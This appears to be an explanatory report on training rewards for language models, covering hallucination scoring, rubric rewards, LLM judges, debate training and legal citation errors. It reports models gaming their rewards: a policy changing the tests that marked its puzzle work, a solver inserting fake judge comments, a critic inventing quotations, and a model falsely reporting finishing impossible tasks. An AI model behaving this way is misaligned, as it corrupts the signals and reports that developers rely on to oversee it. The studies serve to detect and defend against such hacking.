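Even a check that is always accurate can encourage bad answers if the scoring is wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure of an answer gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt, so guessing scores better whenever the guess has some chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way.

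*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in *Nature*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy score was slightly lower.

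Their solution is to subtract points for errors. Let t be the confidence above which a model should answer. A right answer earns 1 point, silence earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

When p equals t, this is t − t = 0, the same as the score for silence. Answering therefore pays only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives it as 2.)

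| Threshold | Cost of an error | Average score if 60% sure | Average score if 80% sure | Average score if 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

No single confidence threshold suits every question. A wrong guess about an acronym's meaning usually does little harm, but one about how many people a lift can carry could be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can guess when the penalty is low and decline to answer when it is high.

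Ordinary accuracy scoring can discourage improvements. In one experiment, four leading models answered each of 4,326 questions twice and declined to give a final answer if the two responses disagreed. This reduced errors in every model, but it also reduced the number of right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

For short factual questions, RLVR developers can easily fix this problem by changing the points, since the check already identifies the errors. The fix is less simple for a long answer, which can mix true claims, false ones and cautious ones. Replacing the check with human approval would not necessarily help, because the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study lowered their ratings more for a refusal than for any other fault.

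### Turning a checklist into a reward

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no single right answer for a program to match. A developer can instead write a rubric for each question and have an LLM judge decide which criteria an answer meets. The usual score is

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They also used a weight of 0.9 for avoiding particular mistakes. Suppose somebody asks about sudden chest pain, and the rubric has five criteria:

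| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to call an ambulance | 1.0 | met | missed |
| Lists possible causes | 0.7 | met | met |
| Asks about other symptoms | 0.7 | missed | met |
| Mentions that stress can feel similar | 0.3 | missed | met |
| Uses plain language | 0.3 | missed | met |
| **Score** | | **1.7/3 = 0.57** | **2.0/3 = 0.67** |

Answer B scores higher without giving the most important piece of advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of weighted sums, because a model can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. One alternative is to give credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. If the first two criteria formed such a group, A would still score 0.57 but B would drop to 0.43.

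Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. Another language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. In the best version of the method, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, without using the formula. The resulting model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on the judge's ratings without a rubric on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The relative gain on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, was 7%.

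The smaller gain, on GPQA, is better evidence that the answers became more accurate, because GPQA has known answers. HealthBench is based on rubrics, and the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers in both training and the test.

The source of the rubrics also mattered. In a separate comparison on HealthBench questions, the model scored 35.9% after training with machine-written rubrics based on reference answers, 34.8% with the doctors' rubrics and 32.0% with machine-written rubrics written without reference answers. It scored 23.9% after training on ratings given without a rubric.

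### When a better rubric score means a worse answer

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether answers that score higher on a rubric are better. They trained a model on medical questions, using a strong LLM judge that usually applied the rubrics correctly. Weaker judges credited many criteria that the answers did not meet, which is a separate problem. Three leading models then compared answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when given the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when judging without them.

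The three models also rated the answers without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Less than 9% depended on whether claims were true or on leaving something out. It is easy to list what a good answer should mention, but impossible to list every false or irrelevant thing an answer might say. After training, the answers were longer and made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones.

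Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with better-balanced rubrics, so they have not shown that the imbalance caused the decline. Most of these rubrics were machine-generated. The doctors' rubrics in HealthBench gave about 22% of their weight to correctness and avoiding unwanted content, but the trained model's answers to HealthBench questions showed the same pattern. Language models also made the comparison without rubrics, and they can miss the same problems. Still, the same models gave opposite verdicts with and without the rubric, so the conflict can't come simply from one set of judges being weaker.

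### An outcome, or approval written in advance?

A rubric is part checklist and part record of what somebody would approve of. Gunjal and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as the special case in which a rubric has one criterion, such as matching a known answer. Yang and colleagues instead group rubrics with reward models and LLM judges as ways to apply people's standards to many answers without asking a person about each one.

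Some criteria are verifiable outcomes, such as whether an answer gives the correct dose of a drug when the dose is known. Others are matters of approval, such as whether the answer is sympathetic enough, even if somebody wrote the requirement down in advance. People also have to judge which criteria to include and how to weight them. In the chest-pain example, each criterion could be judged correctly and the total would still favour the more dangerous answer because of the weights they chose.

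A rubric, like the checklist in Arnal and colleagues' study, is written before the answers, so persuasive answers cannot influence it. But a judge who follows it strictly will ignore any problem its writer did not foresee. The maintainers in METR's study, by contrast, could reject a change for any reason, including one that nobody had thought to test.

Developers can also combine the two kinds of reward. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, one project used known answers for questions that had them and rubrics for open-ended questions, and this worked better than either alone. Other researchers used rubrics in mathematics to penalise faulty reasoning that a check of the final answer would have missed.

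### Combining a check with examples of human work

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, avoid the need to write down everything that makes an answer good. They collect examples of good work and train a second model, called a discriminator, to tell these examples from the policy's answers. The policy's reward is

reward = (1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) × discriminator's probability that the answer is one of the examples

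A failed answer earns nothing, however natural it looks. Among answers that pass, the reward is higher for those that resemble the examples. The discriminator keeps training as the policy changes, so a new trick becomes less profitable once the policy uses it often. With an ideal discriminator, the probability for any feature of an answer is

share of examples with the feature / (share of examples with it + share of the policy's answers with it)

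Suppose cheating occurs in 10% of the examples and 90% of the policy's passing answers. A cheating answer then scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1, and an honest one scores 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9.

The researchers tested the method on three tasks:

- **Repairing programs.** Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about the same as with RLVR. The repairs were small, like those made by people, whereas the RLVR model tended to rewrite the whole program even though its instructions told it not to.
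- **Writing stories.** An LLM judge compared the model's stories with human ones, and the share it preferred rose from 2% to 22%. RLVR did slightly better on this measure, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. This task had no truly verifiable outcome, because the "check" in training was another LLM judge's preference.
- **Solving arithmetic puzzles with code.** The model could change the tests that marked its work. The RLVR model learned to do this and largely stopped solving the puzzles. With the discriminator, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as when the researchers trained a model on tests it could not change.

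The result most relevant to reward hacking is the cheating rate, which was 1% with the discriminator and more than 96% with RLVR, even when the researchers added a KL penalty. They suggest that the penalty failed because it compares answers token by token, and a cheating answer can reuse most of the tokens of an honest one. Multiplying the two parts of the reward also mattered, because when the researchers added them instead, a cheating answer could still earn points for passing the altered tests.

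The examples for the puzzles came from another AI model, o4-mini, which cheated in about 10% of them. In theory, an ideal discriminator would lead the policy to cheat at about the same rate, so a rate of 1% is better than the method guarantees. The cheating was also easy to recognise from the finished files. The discriminator would be less useful against errors that don't make bad work look different from good work, such as a plausible false date.

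Examples also can't replace checking whether an answer is correct. When Damani and colleagues rewarded only resemblance to human repairs, the model made small changes but did not become more accurate. Using both signals lowers the reward for a correct answer that looks unlike any of the examples. This discourages needless rewrites, but it would also discourage a discovery like AlphaGo's Move 37.

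## Whether checkers stay reliable when models train against them

Damani and colleagues' discriminator kept learning as the policy changed, so a trick stopped earning reward once it became common. But an LLM judge often stays fixed during training. The policy then gets thousands of attempts to find wrong answers the judge accepts, so a judge that was fairly accurate at the start can be nearly useless by the end.

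Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied an extreme case in which the same model writes and judges the answers. Developers like this arrangement because it needs neither people nor an answer key. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics questions and judged them without seeing the answer key. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained the model to prefer the accepted ones. A program also compared the final answers with the answer key, but only to measure accuracy.

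On the full test of 1,319 questions, a 4-billion-parameter model accepted 72% of its own answers before training and 94% after, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers it accepted after training had arithmetic errors but were neatly laid out and shorter on average than before, so tricks of length or formatting don't explain the increase. When Zhou used the answer key as the reward and kept everything else the same, acceptance hardly changed and accuracy rose by 3 points. The higher acceptance rate therefore came from rewarding the judge's verdicts.

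### Answering before judging

When Zhou told the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject an answer when unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and counted an acceptance only if the two matched. The false positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout.

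A short argument explains why the rate can be so low. Suppose the policy's answer is wrong and the judge reaches its own answer independently. The judge accepts only if the two match, and an answer that matches a wrong one is also wrong. So

false positive rate = P(judge makes the same mistake) ≤ P(judge makes any mistake) = 1 − judge's accuracy

The limit on the share of wrong answers a judge accepts depends on its accuracy on the questions the policy got wrong. If both models find the same questions hard, that accuracy drops and the limit rises. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, so it should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. It accepted fewer because a judge that makes an arithmetic mistake will rarely get the same wrong number as the policy. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the false positive rate would equal the judge's error rate.

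The limit also provides a way to test whether a judge's solution is independent of the answer it is grading. If a judge can solve 93% of the problems but accepts 71.9% of wrong answers after supposedly solving and comparing, the answer in front of it must be influencing its solution. Zhou calls this anchoring and credits the improvement to making the judge commit to its own answer first. Some of the improvement may also come from how the two procedures reached a verdict, since one let the judge choose a score and the other required a match.

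Having a judge write its own solution first works only if the judge can do the task. Zhou also had judges pick the best of 16 programs for each coding problem. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge accepted its chosen programs at a rate 59 points above their true pass rate. Writing its own solution first widened the gap to 64 points, because most of those solutions were wrong. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, writing a solution first narrowed the gap from 38 points to 23.

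A judge that solves nearly every problem could write the answer key itself, so this method amounts to solving the problem again. It is most useful when the policy is weaker than the judge or has less time to reason. Zhou also used the method as the reward, in a version where the judge was not shown the policy's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy did not improve.

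### Why three judges were little better than one

If one judge is easy to fool, a developer might require several to agree. In the case described earlier, requiring agreement between two judges with unrelated mistakes cut the false positive rate from 40% to 16%. Adding judges protects much less when they all respond to the same signs of apparent correctness.

Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look plausible. Each of three judges accepts the plausible ones 90% of the time and the others 10% of the time, so each accepts half of all wrong answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept 0.5³ = 12.5%. But they tend to accept the same ones, so the real figure is

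0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

If training then makes every wrong answer plausible, the three judges unanimously accept 72.9% of them, and a majority vote would accept 97%. Zhou proves that when judges respond to a shared signal of plausibility, no rule that treats an extra vote in favour as a reason to accept can avoid this problem.

To test this, Zhou gave the policy's wrong answers to judges from three model families. Only the Qwen judge had been used in training.

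| Share of wrong answers accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three, if their mistakes were unrelated | 24% | 47% |
| All three, as measured | 44% | 55% |

The panel accepted almost as many wrong answers as its strictest member did alone. These figures come from the run with the smallest effect. Over three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training. Even judges with unrelated mistakes would have accepted nearly half the wrong answers (fourth row), because training against one judge had also made the other two less reliable.

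Rewarding the model for the panel's agreement did not help. The share of wrong answers accepted by all three panel members rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a larger judge not used in training rose from 56% to 85%.

### How much room there is for error

Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by turning off the model's step-by-step reasoning and asking for only a final answer and a brief explanation. This matters a great deal, because a judge can give undeserved credit only to wrong answers:

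acceptance rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

At 20% accuracy, the gap between the judge's approval rate and the model's accuracy can be at most 80 points, and it reached 74. When a model of the same size could reason normally, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap after training was under 9 points. The judge still accepted 54% of this model's remaining errors, but the gap was smaller because there were fewer of them.

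The policies in these training runs had at most 14 billion parameters, and the main tests used school mathematics, which the leading models of late 2026 rarely get wrong. The results are more relevant to tasks those models still often fail. The effect may not appear even on those tasks, since when Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as both policy and judge, acceptance rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

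### Judge quality or the gap in ability?

Developers expect to use older models to judge newer ones, so it would help to know what makes a judge vulnerable to hacking. The damage might depend on the gap in ability between the policy and the judge, or mainly on how good the judge is. Wang (2026) compared these theories in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by training policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against judges with 0.6 to 8 billion, running each of the 12 combinations two to four times.

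The judges saw a mathematics problem and a solution and answered yes or no, without reasoning first. After policies were trained against them, the judges accepted a larger share of answers to new questions in all 11 conditions where Wang recorded acceptance. Average accuracy on those questions never rose by more than 4 points in any condition. The smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% when it was trained against a judge with 1 billion parameters.

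A 7-billion-parameter judge, for example, missed an addition error. The policy correctly worked out that Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, but then added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer.

As a control, Wang rewarded both policies for correct answers during training. The larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges' rewards probably explain its earlier lack of progress. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9). It may not have been able to learn much from such short training with any reward, so its flat accuracy isn't evidence against the judges.

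A developer watching the training answers could have missed the problem because their accuracy rose at first in 11 of the 12 cells, by 15 points in one. Where Wang investigated the rise, the policy was mostly giving its most likely answer more consistently, and that answer was right no more often than before. The same thing happened early in training when the reward was for correct answers.

Wang measured each judge's quality by the chance that it scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect judge. Better judges ended up less deeply fooled, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the gap in ability between judge and policy was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero. Two comparisons that Wang chose in advance also counted against the gap theory. In one, the judge with the larger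 advantage over its policy was fooled 3.5 times as fast.

Twelve cells are too few to decide between the theories, and the design makes it harder. Wang defined the gap as

log-odds of the judge's quality − log-odds of the policy's accuracy

With only two policies, the second term of the gap takes only two values, so the gap and the judge's quality rise and fall together within each group. The interval for the difference between their correlations with the damage ran from −0.95 to 0.00. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The study therefore provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the models they supervise, the case that worries developers most.

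A judge's size alone is also a poor guide to its reliability. When the smaller policy trained against judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Wang found that false positives rose by 37% of the possible increase for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo.

### When the software around the judge fails

Optimisation can also exploit the ordinary software that processes a judge's verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that automatically rewrote the instructions of an LLM judge of code quality, keeping whichever version produced scores closest to a reference set. One version replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then responded without scores, and the software silently filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was close to the average, the typical error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder version.

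Wahi now rejects any change that fails a simple mechanical check, even if the LLM judge approves it. The judge still decides questions that mechanical checks can't settle, such as whether a new instruction is a general rule or just a memorised test case.

### Training with a critic

Debate offers another defence. The policy may learn to fool a fixed judge, but a critic that trains alongside it can learn to point out its mistakes. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this on competition mathematics with the following game:

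1. A solver writes a solution.
2. A critic reads it and writes a short criticism.
3. A judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic receives the rest.

The experiment trained one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, as both solver and critic. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The solver's accuracy started slightly below that figure and soon passed it. The experiment used known answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that used them as the reward.

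With a judge but no critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% when a critic was added, and at 77.3% when the reward came from known answers instead. Adding the critic therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points lost by relying on the judge, or about 45%.

The two-point gain is small. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. But debate training used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so slower training could account for some of the stability.

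The solver's behaviour suggests that the critic made a difference, though. When the solver trained alone, it learned to insert text that looked like the judge's own comments. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its answers. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. When the solver trained with a critic, it did not learn to insert such text.

Two simpler ideas failed. Having the judge choose the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking than having it evaluate one at a time. Instructing the solver to write in short numbered steps made its accuracy peak at a lower level and then fall quickly.

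### The critic can fool the judge too

The critic also earns its reward by persuading the judge. In early experiments without a length limit, its criticisms grew longer until it won almost every debate, and Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy collapsed. To keep the game balanced, they had to limit the critic to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the run. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

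Even with the limit, the critic quibbled over the wording of problems and announced catastrophic flaws in capital letters. The usual instructions told it to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, but it stopped doing so during training because it got no reward for this. When the researchers weakened the judge by making it answer briefly without reasoning, the critic started inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

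Kenton and colleagues can accept a dishonest critic because they discard it after training, and users see only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a highly motivated lawyer who argues a case whether or not it is true. This reasoning assumes that the judge still favours correct solutions after hearing the critic.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in a similar game. With a much weaker Llama judge, the solver's accuracy kept rising even as the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In the longer version of the game, it first agreed with the solver, then denounced the solution in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

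This is possible because the solver learns from differences in reward. The training method subtracts the average reward for a question from each attempt's reward, much as GRPO does. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, and half the attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.125, so a correct solution averages 0.075 above that and a wrong one 0.075 below. A lenient judge that accepted 90% and 75% would produce the same differences from the average. A harsh critic therefore does limited harm unless it narrows the gap between the two acceptance rates.

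The two studies agree that critics learn to exploit judges, but they differ on whether the judge stays reliable. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the other team's easier problems, which the solver and judge could mostly handle from the start. The strict word limits are another likely reason. Wells and colleagues plotted only one run of each version and had put more effort into the debate prompts than into those for the version without a critic, so they do not claim to have shown that debate is better.

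It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues selected the best of many attempts instead of training a model. More rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit, but optimising the critic along with the solver brought no measurable further benefit. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, however, a fixed critic was no better than having no critic.

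The judge needs some ability of its own. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beat a single adviser only when the judge's ability was above a certain level. Zhou's coding experiment had a similar threshold for judges that answer first.

### Judging research

All these experiments used tasks with known answers so that researchers could see when the judge was wrong. Much of the work people want to hand over to AI, such as research, has no answer key. AI already does a lot of research. In Wang's study, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper, while Wang designed the study and checked the results.

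*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell a sound experiment from a flawed one. The researchers had a language model plant one serious flaw in a copy of each of a set of experiments from leading machine-learning conferences. For instance, the flawed version might change two things at once, so that nobody could tell which caused the result. The flaw usually changed about 2% of a 1,050-word description. The benchmark contains 1,858 pairs of sound and flawed experiments, after the researchers removed pairs that were easy for several models.

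A model got credit for a pair only if it chose the sound design regardless of which design it read first. Claude Opus 5 did this 77.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Some models' choices depended heavily on the order. Opus 4.6 chose correctly in about 66% of single comparisons, but it was correct in both orders for only 43% of pairs. One flawed design left certain failures out of its calculations. A model called this omission a red flag when it read the sound design first, but praised it when it read the flawed design first.

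Models often noticed the planted change but then reasoned that it was acceptable. They treated a flawed procedure as rigorous because the description was specific, or as valid because it was common practice. Both features made the flawed designs look correct, although nobody had optimized the designs to exploit them. Telling the models that one design contained a flaw improved their accuracy, and naming the type of flaw helped more, but a reviewer of real research rarely has that information.

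Reviewers also rarely have a sound version of a flawed design to compare it with. When Opus 5 scored each design separately, it rated the sound one higher in only 68.8% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Some of the models' apparent mistakes are probably errors in the benchmark. People with graduate training in the field checked a sample, from which the researchers estimate that 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. Among the sampled pairs that all three of the strongest models got wrong in an earlier comparison, only 66% contained such a flaw.

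### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training could make errors in AI research harder to find. If models are rewarded for reviewers' approval, the errors that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers overlook. AI systems may also make different mistakes from people, so reviewers won't know where to look. These systems may also produce more work than anyone has time to read carefully.

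The concern is greatest when researchers use the results to decide whether a new AI system is safe. They can't release it to see whether it causes a disaster, so they rely on indirect evidence and have to judge how much it proves. In most sciences, later experiments expose bad judgements. Bowkis and colleagues fear that here the correction would come too late.

Related errors make matters worse. Suppose ten studies all find a system safe, and each would have had a 50% chance of saying so even if the system were dangerous. If the studies are independent, the chance of ten false reassurances is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Now suppose they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that all ten come out reassuring whenever it is. The chance rises to

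0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = about 10%

That is a hundred times higher, although no individual study looks any weaker.

Debate breaks a large question into parts that a person can judge, but it may not solve this problem because some of the parts may be as disputed as the whole. Experts could disagree, for example, on how much an experiment with a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a new system. Bowkis and colleagues still think breaking up the question helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true in safety research.

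Their case rests on argument rather than an experiment. They cite evidence that current models make such errors, including a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing impossible programming tasks 29% of the time. They concede that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch, and they have not measured whether reviewers miss more mistakes in AI research than in human research.

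## What the choice of signal means in law, finance and infrastructure

An error that reviewers miss in AI safety research may stay hidden until a system does harm. In law, finance and infrastructure, mistakes are usually discovered sooner, though this can take anywhere from seconds to decades, and the person who approved the work is often not the one harmed. A developer choosing a reward for these fields therefore has to consider what can be checked, how soon and by whom, and who is harmed if an error gets through.

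### Law: the layers of a citation

American lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. A single citation makes several claims at once, and some are much easier to check than others. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, give a good example from Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool. In an answer about abortion law, the tool relied on a test called the "undue burden" standard and linked to a case called *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. A lawyer who wanted to use this answer would have to ask five questions:

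1. **Does the case exist?** *Reynolds* does. A program can look this up. The non-profit Free Law Project offers a tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database, as Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains.
2. **Is the quotation exact?** A program can compare any quoted words with the text of the decision. It will have more trouble telling whether the court was giving its own view or summarising an argument that it went on to reject.
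3. **Does the case support the point?** Somebody has to read it. *Reynolds* does describe the undue burden standard, so it could pass a quick reading.
4. **Is it still good law?** Lawyers use a *citator*, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, and Lexis+ AI showed it with a positive symbol. But the standard came from an older case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022.
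5. **Does the argument persuade?** Only the judge can settle this.

The first two questions suit a verifiable reward, and a citator helps with the fourth, though here it would have been falsely reassuring. A developer who rewarded only real cases and exact quotations would remove the most embarrassing errors. But that reward would not favor a case that supports the point over one that merely sounds relevant. Magesh and colleagues consider citing a real case that doesn't support the point potentially more dangerous than inventing one, because the error is harder to spot.

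In law, the case for human approval is strongest on the fifth question, because a brief is meant to persuade a court. But a brief that reads well can still hurt the client. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or left out strong arguments made in earlier filings. A lawyer who knows the case might notice a missing argument that a reader new to it would not.

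#### What the research tools got wrong

Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial tools in 2024 on just over 200 legal questions and reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly cited a source as support. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions but did better than GPT-4 without a legal database.

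The range understates the risk to someone who relies on the answers. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, the worst of the three on this measure, was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated 33% of the time. The rest of its answers were incomplete, but users can see that a refusal is useless and that an uncited answer needs more work. Of the complete answers, 44% (33 / (33 + 42)) were wrong or wrongly supported.

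LexisNexis advertised its linked citations as free of hallucinations. This could be true in a narrow sense, because the links led to real documents. But when the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it linked to a real case by a different judge.

These figures are out of date. The companies have had more than two years to improve their products, and LexisNexis released a second version soon after the test. The distinction between a source that exists and a source that supports the claim is still useful.

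#### Counting the errors that courts find

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions involving material that AI made up. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives the total on November 23 as 2,334 cases. The quarterly count for 2026 has been falling:

| Quarter of 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
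| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to November 23 | 117 |

At the same pace, the fourth quarter would end at about 200. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and he does not regard hallucinations as a major problem in the courts. Supporters of verifiable checks would predict this improvement, since software can easily look up whether a case exists.

The count doesn't include errors that went unnoticed. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material. Most entries involve fake citations, which anyone can expose by looking up the cited case. If models now make fewer fake citations and more subtle errors, the number of recorded cases could fall faster than the number of errors.

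#### When a large firm's review failed

Most of the people in the database represented themselves, but the problem also occurs at firms that can easily afford to check their work. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) calls Sullivan & Cromwell one of Wall Street's prominent firms. On April 9, 2026, the firm filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later, it wrote to the judge to apologise for inaccurate citations and other errors, some of them AI hallucinations (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026).

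The firm required its lawyers to complete two training modules before using AI, and in that training it instructed them to "trust nothing and verify everything". In this case they did not follow the policy. The firm's separate procedure for reviewing citations should have caught the errors however they arose, but it also failed.

The list of corrections covers several kinds of citation error. The firm changed the volume, page and year for one case, replaced wording it had attributed to courts, and changed its description of a ruling from granting discovery (access to the other side's evidence) to finding that service of a subpoena was proper. A database lookup would not have caught that last mistake. According to the letter, some errors seem to have been partly or wholly manual, but the list does not show which.

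Another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed out the problem. Courts have relied on opposing lawyers for this kind of independent checking for centuries, and debate training borrows the idea. But the motion had asked for some relief *ex parte*, meaning that the court would act before hearing from the other side. A judge may have to decide such a request without the opposing lawyers, the only readers paid to find fault with it.

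#### Who pays for a false citation

When a legal brief cites cases that don't exist, the opponent is often the first to waste time looking for them. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (AFP, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a New York judge, Linda Kevins, warned that such filings waste the time and money of the other side and the court, and can harm the reputation of judges whose names are attached to bogus opinions.

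Courts can shift some of the cost of false citations back to the lawyer who filed them. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. The judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case, which can penalize a client who never saw the brief.

An error in a court's own decision can spread further. The federal judge Neals withdrew one of his opinions in 2025 after defence lawyers spotted mistakes. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley about AI in the courts, he explained that he did not want anyone, including people without lawyers, to rely on the opinion in later cases.

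For a legal model's citations, direct checks give a faster and cleaner signal than the result of the case. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win despite hallucinations because they were right on the merits. Rewarding a model for those wins would also reward the false citations, while a model that cited everything correctly for a hopeless client would be penalised. Cases also take months or years, and most arguments never get a separate verdict.

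Courts have started to specify who should check citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* quotes a change to one set of court rules that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". ComplexDiscovery reports that Judge Glickman rejected the idea that every lawyer listed on a brief must check every citation, and said the job generally belongs to the main drafter. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a case in Delaware where the court found that three lawyers had broken the rules of conduct over AI-generated authorities. It fined only two of them, and the third had received the brief at the last minute.

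Having the drafter check the cited cases makes responsibility clear, but the drafter is also the person most likely to have read the model's explanation first. A second reader who starts from the cited case is more likely to notice that it doesn't fit the argument.

#### Advice without a lawyer

People who ask a chatbot for legal advice at home have no opponent or judge to test the answer before they act on it. In *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders et al., 2024), participants who did not know who had written the advice were more willing to act on a language model's than on a lawyer's. In a further experiment, participants could tell the two apart more often than chance, but far from perfectly.

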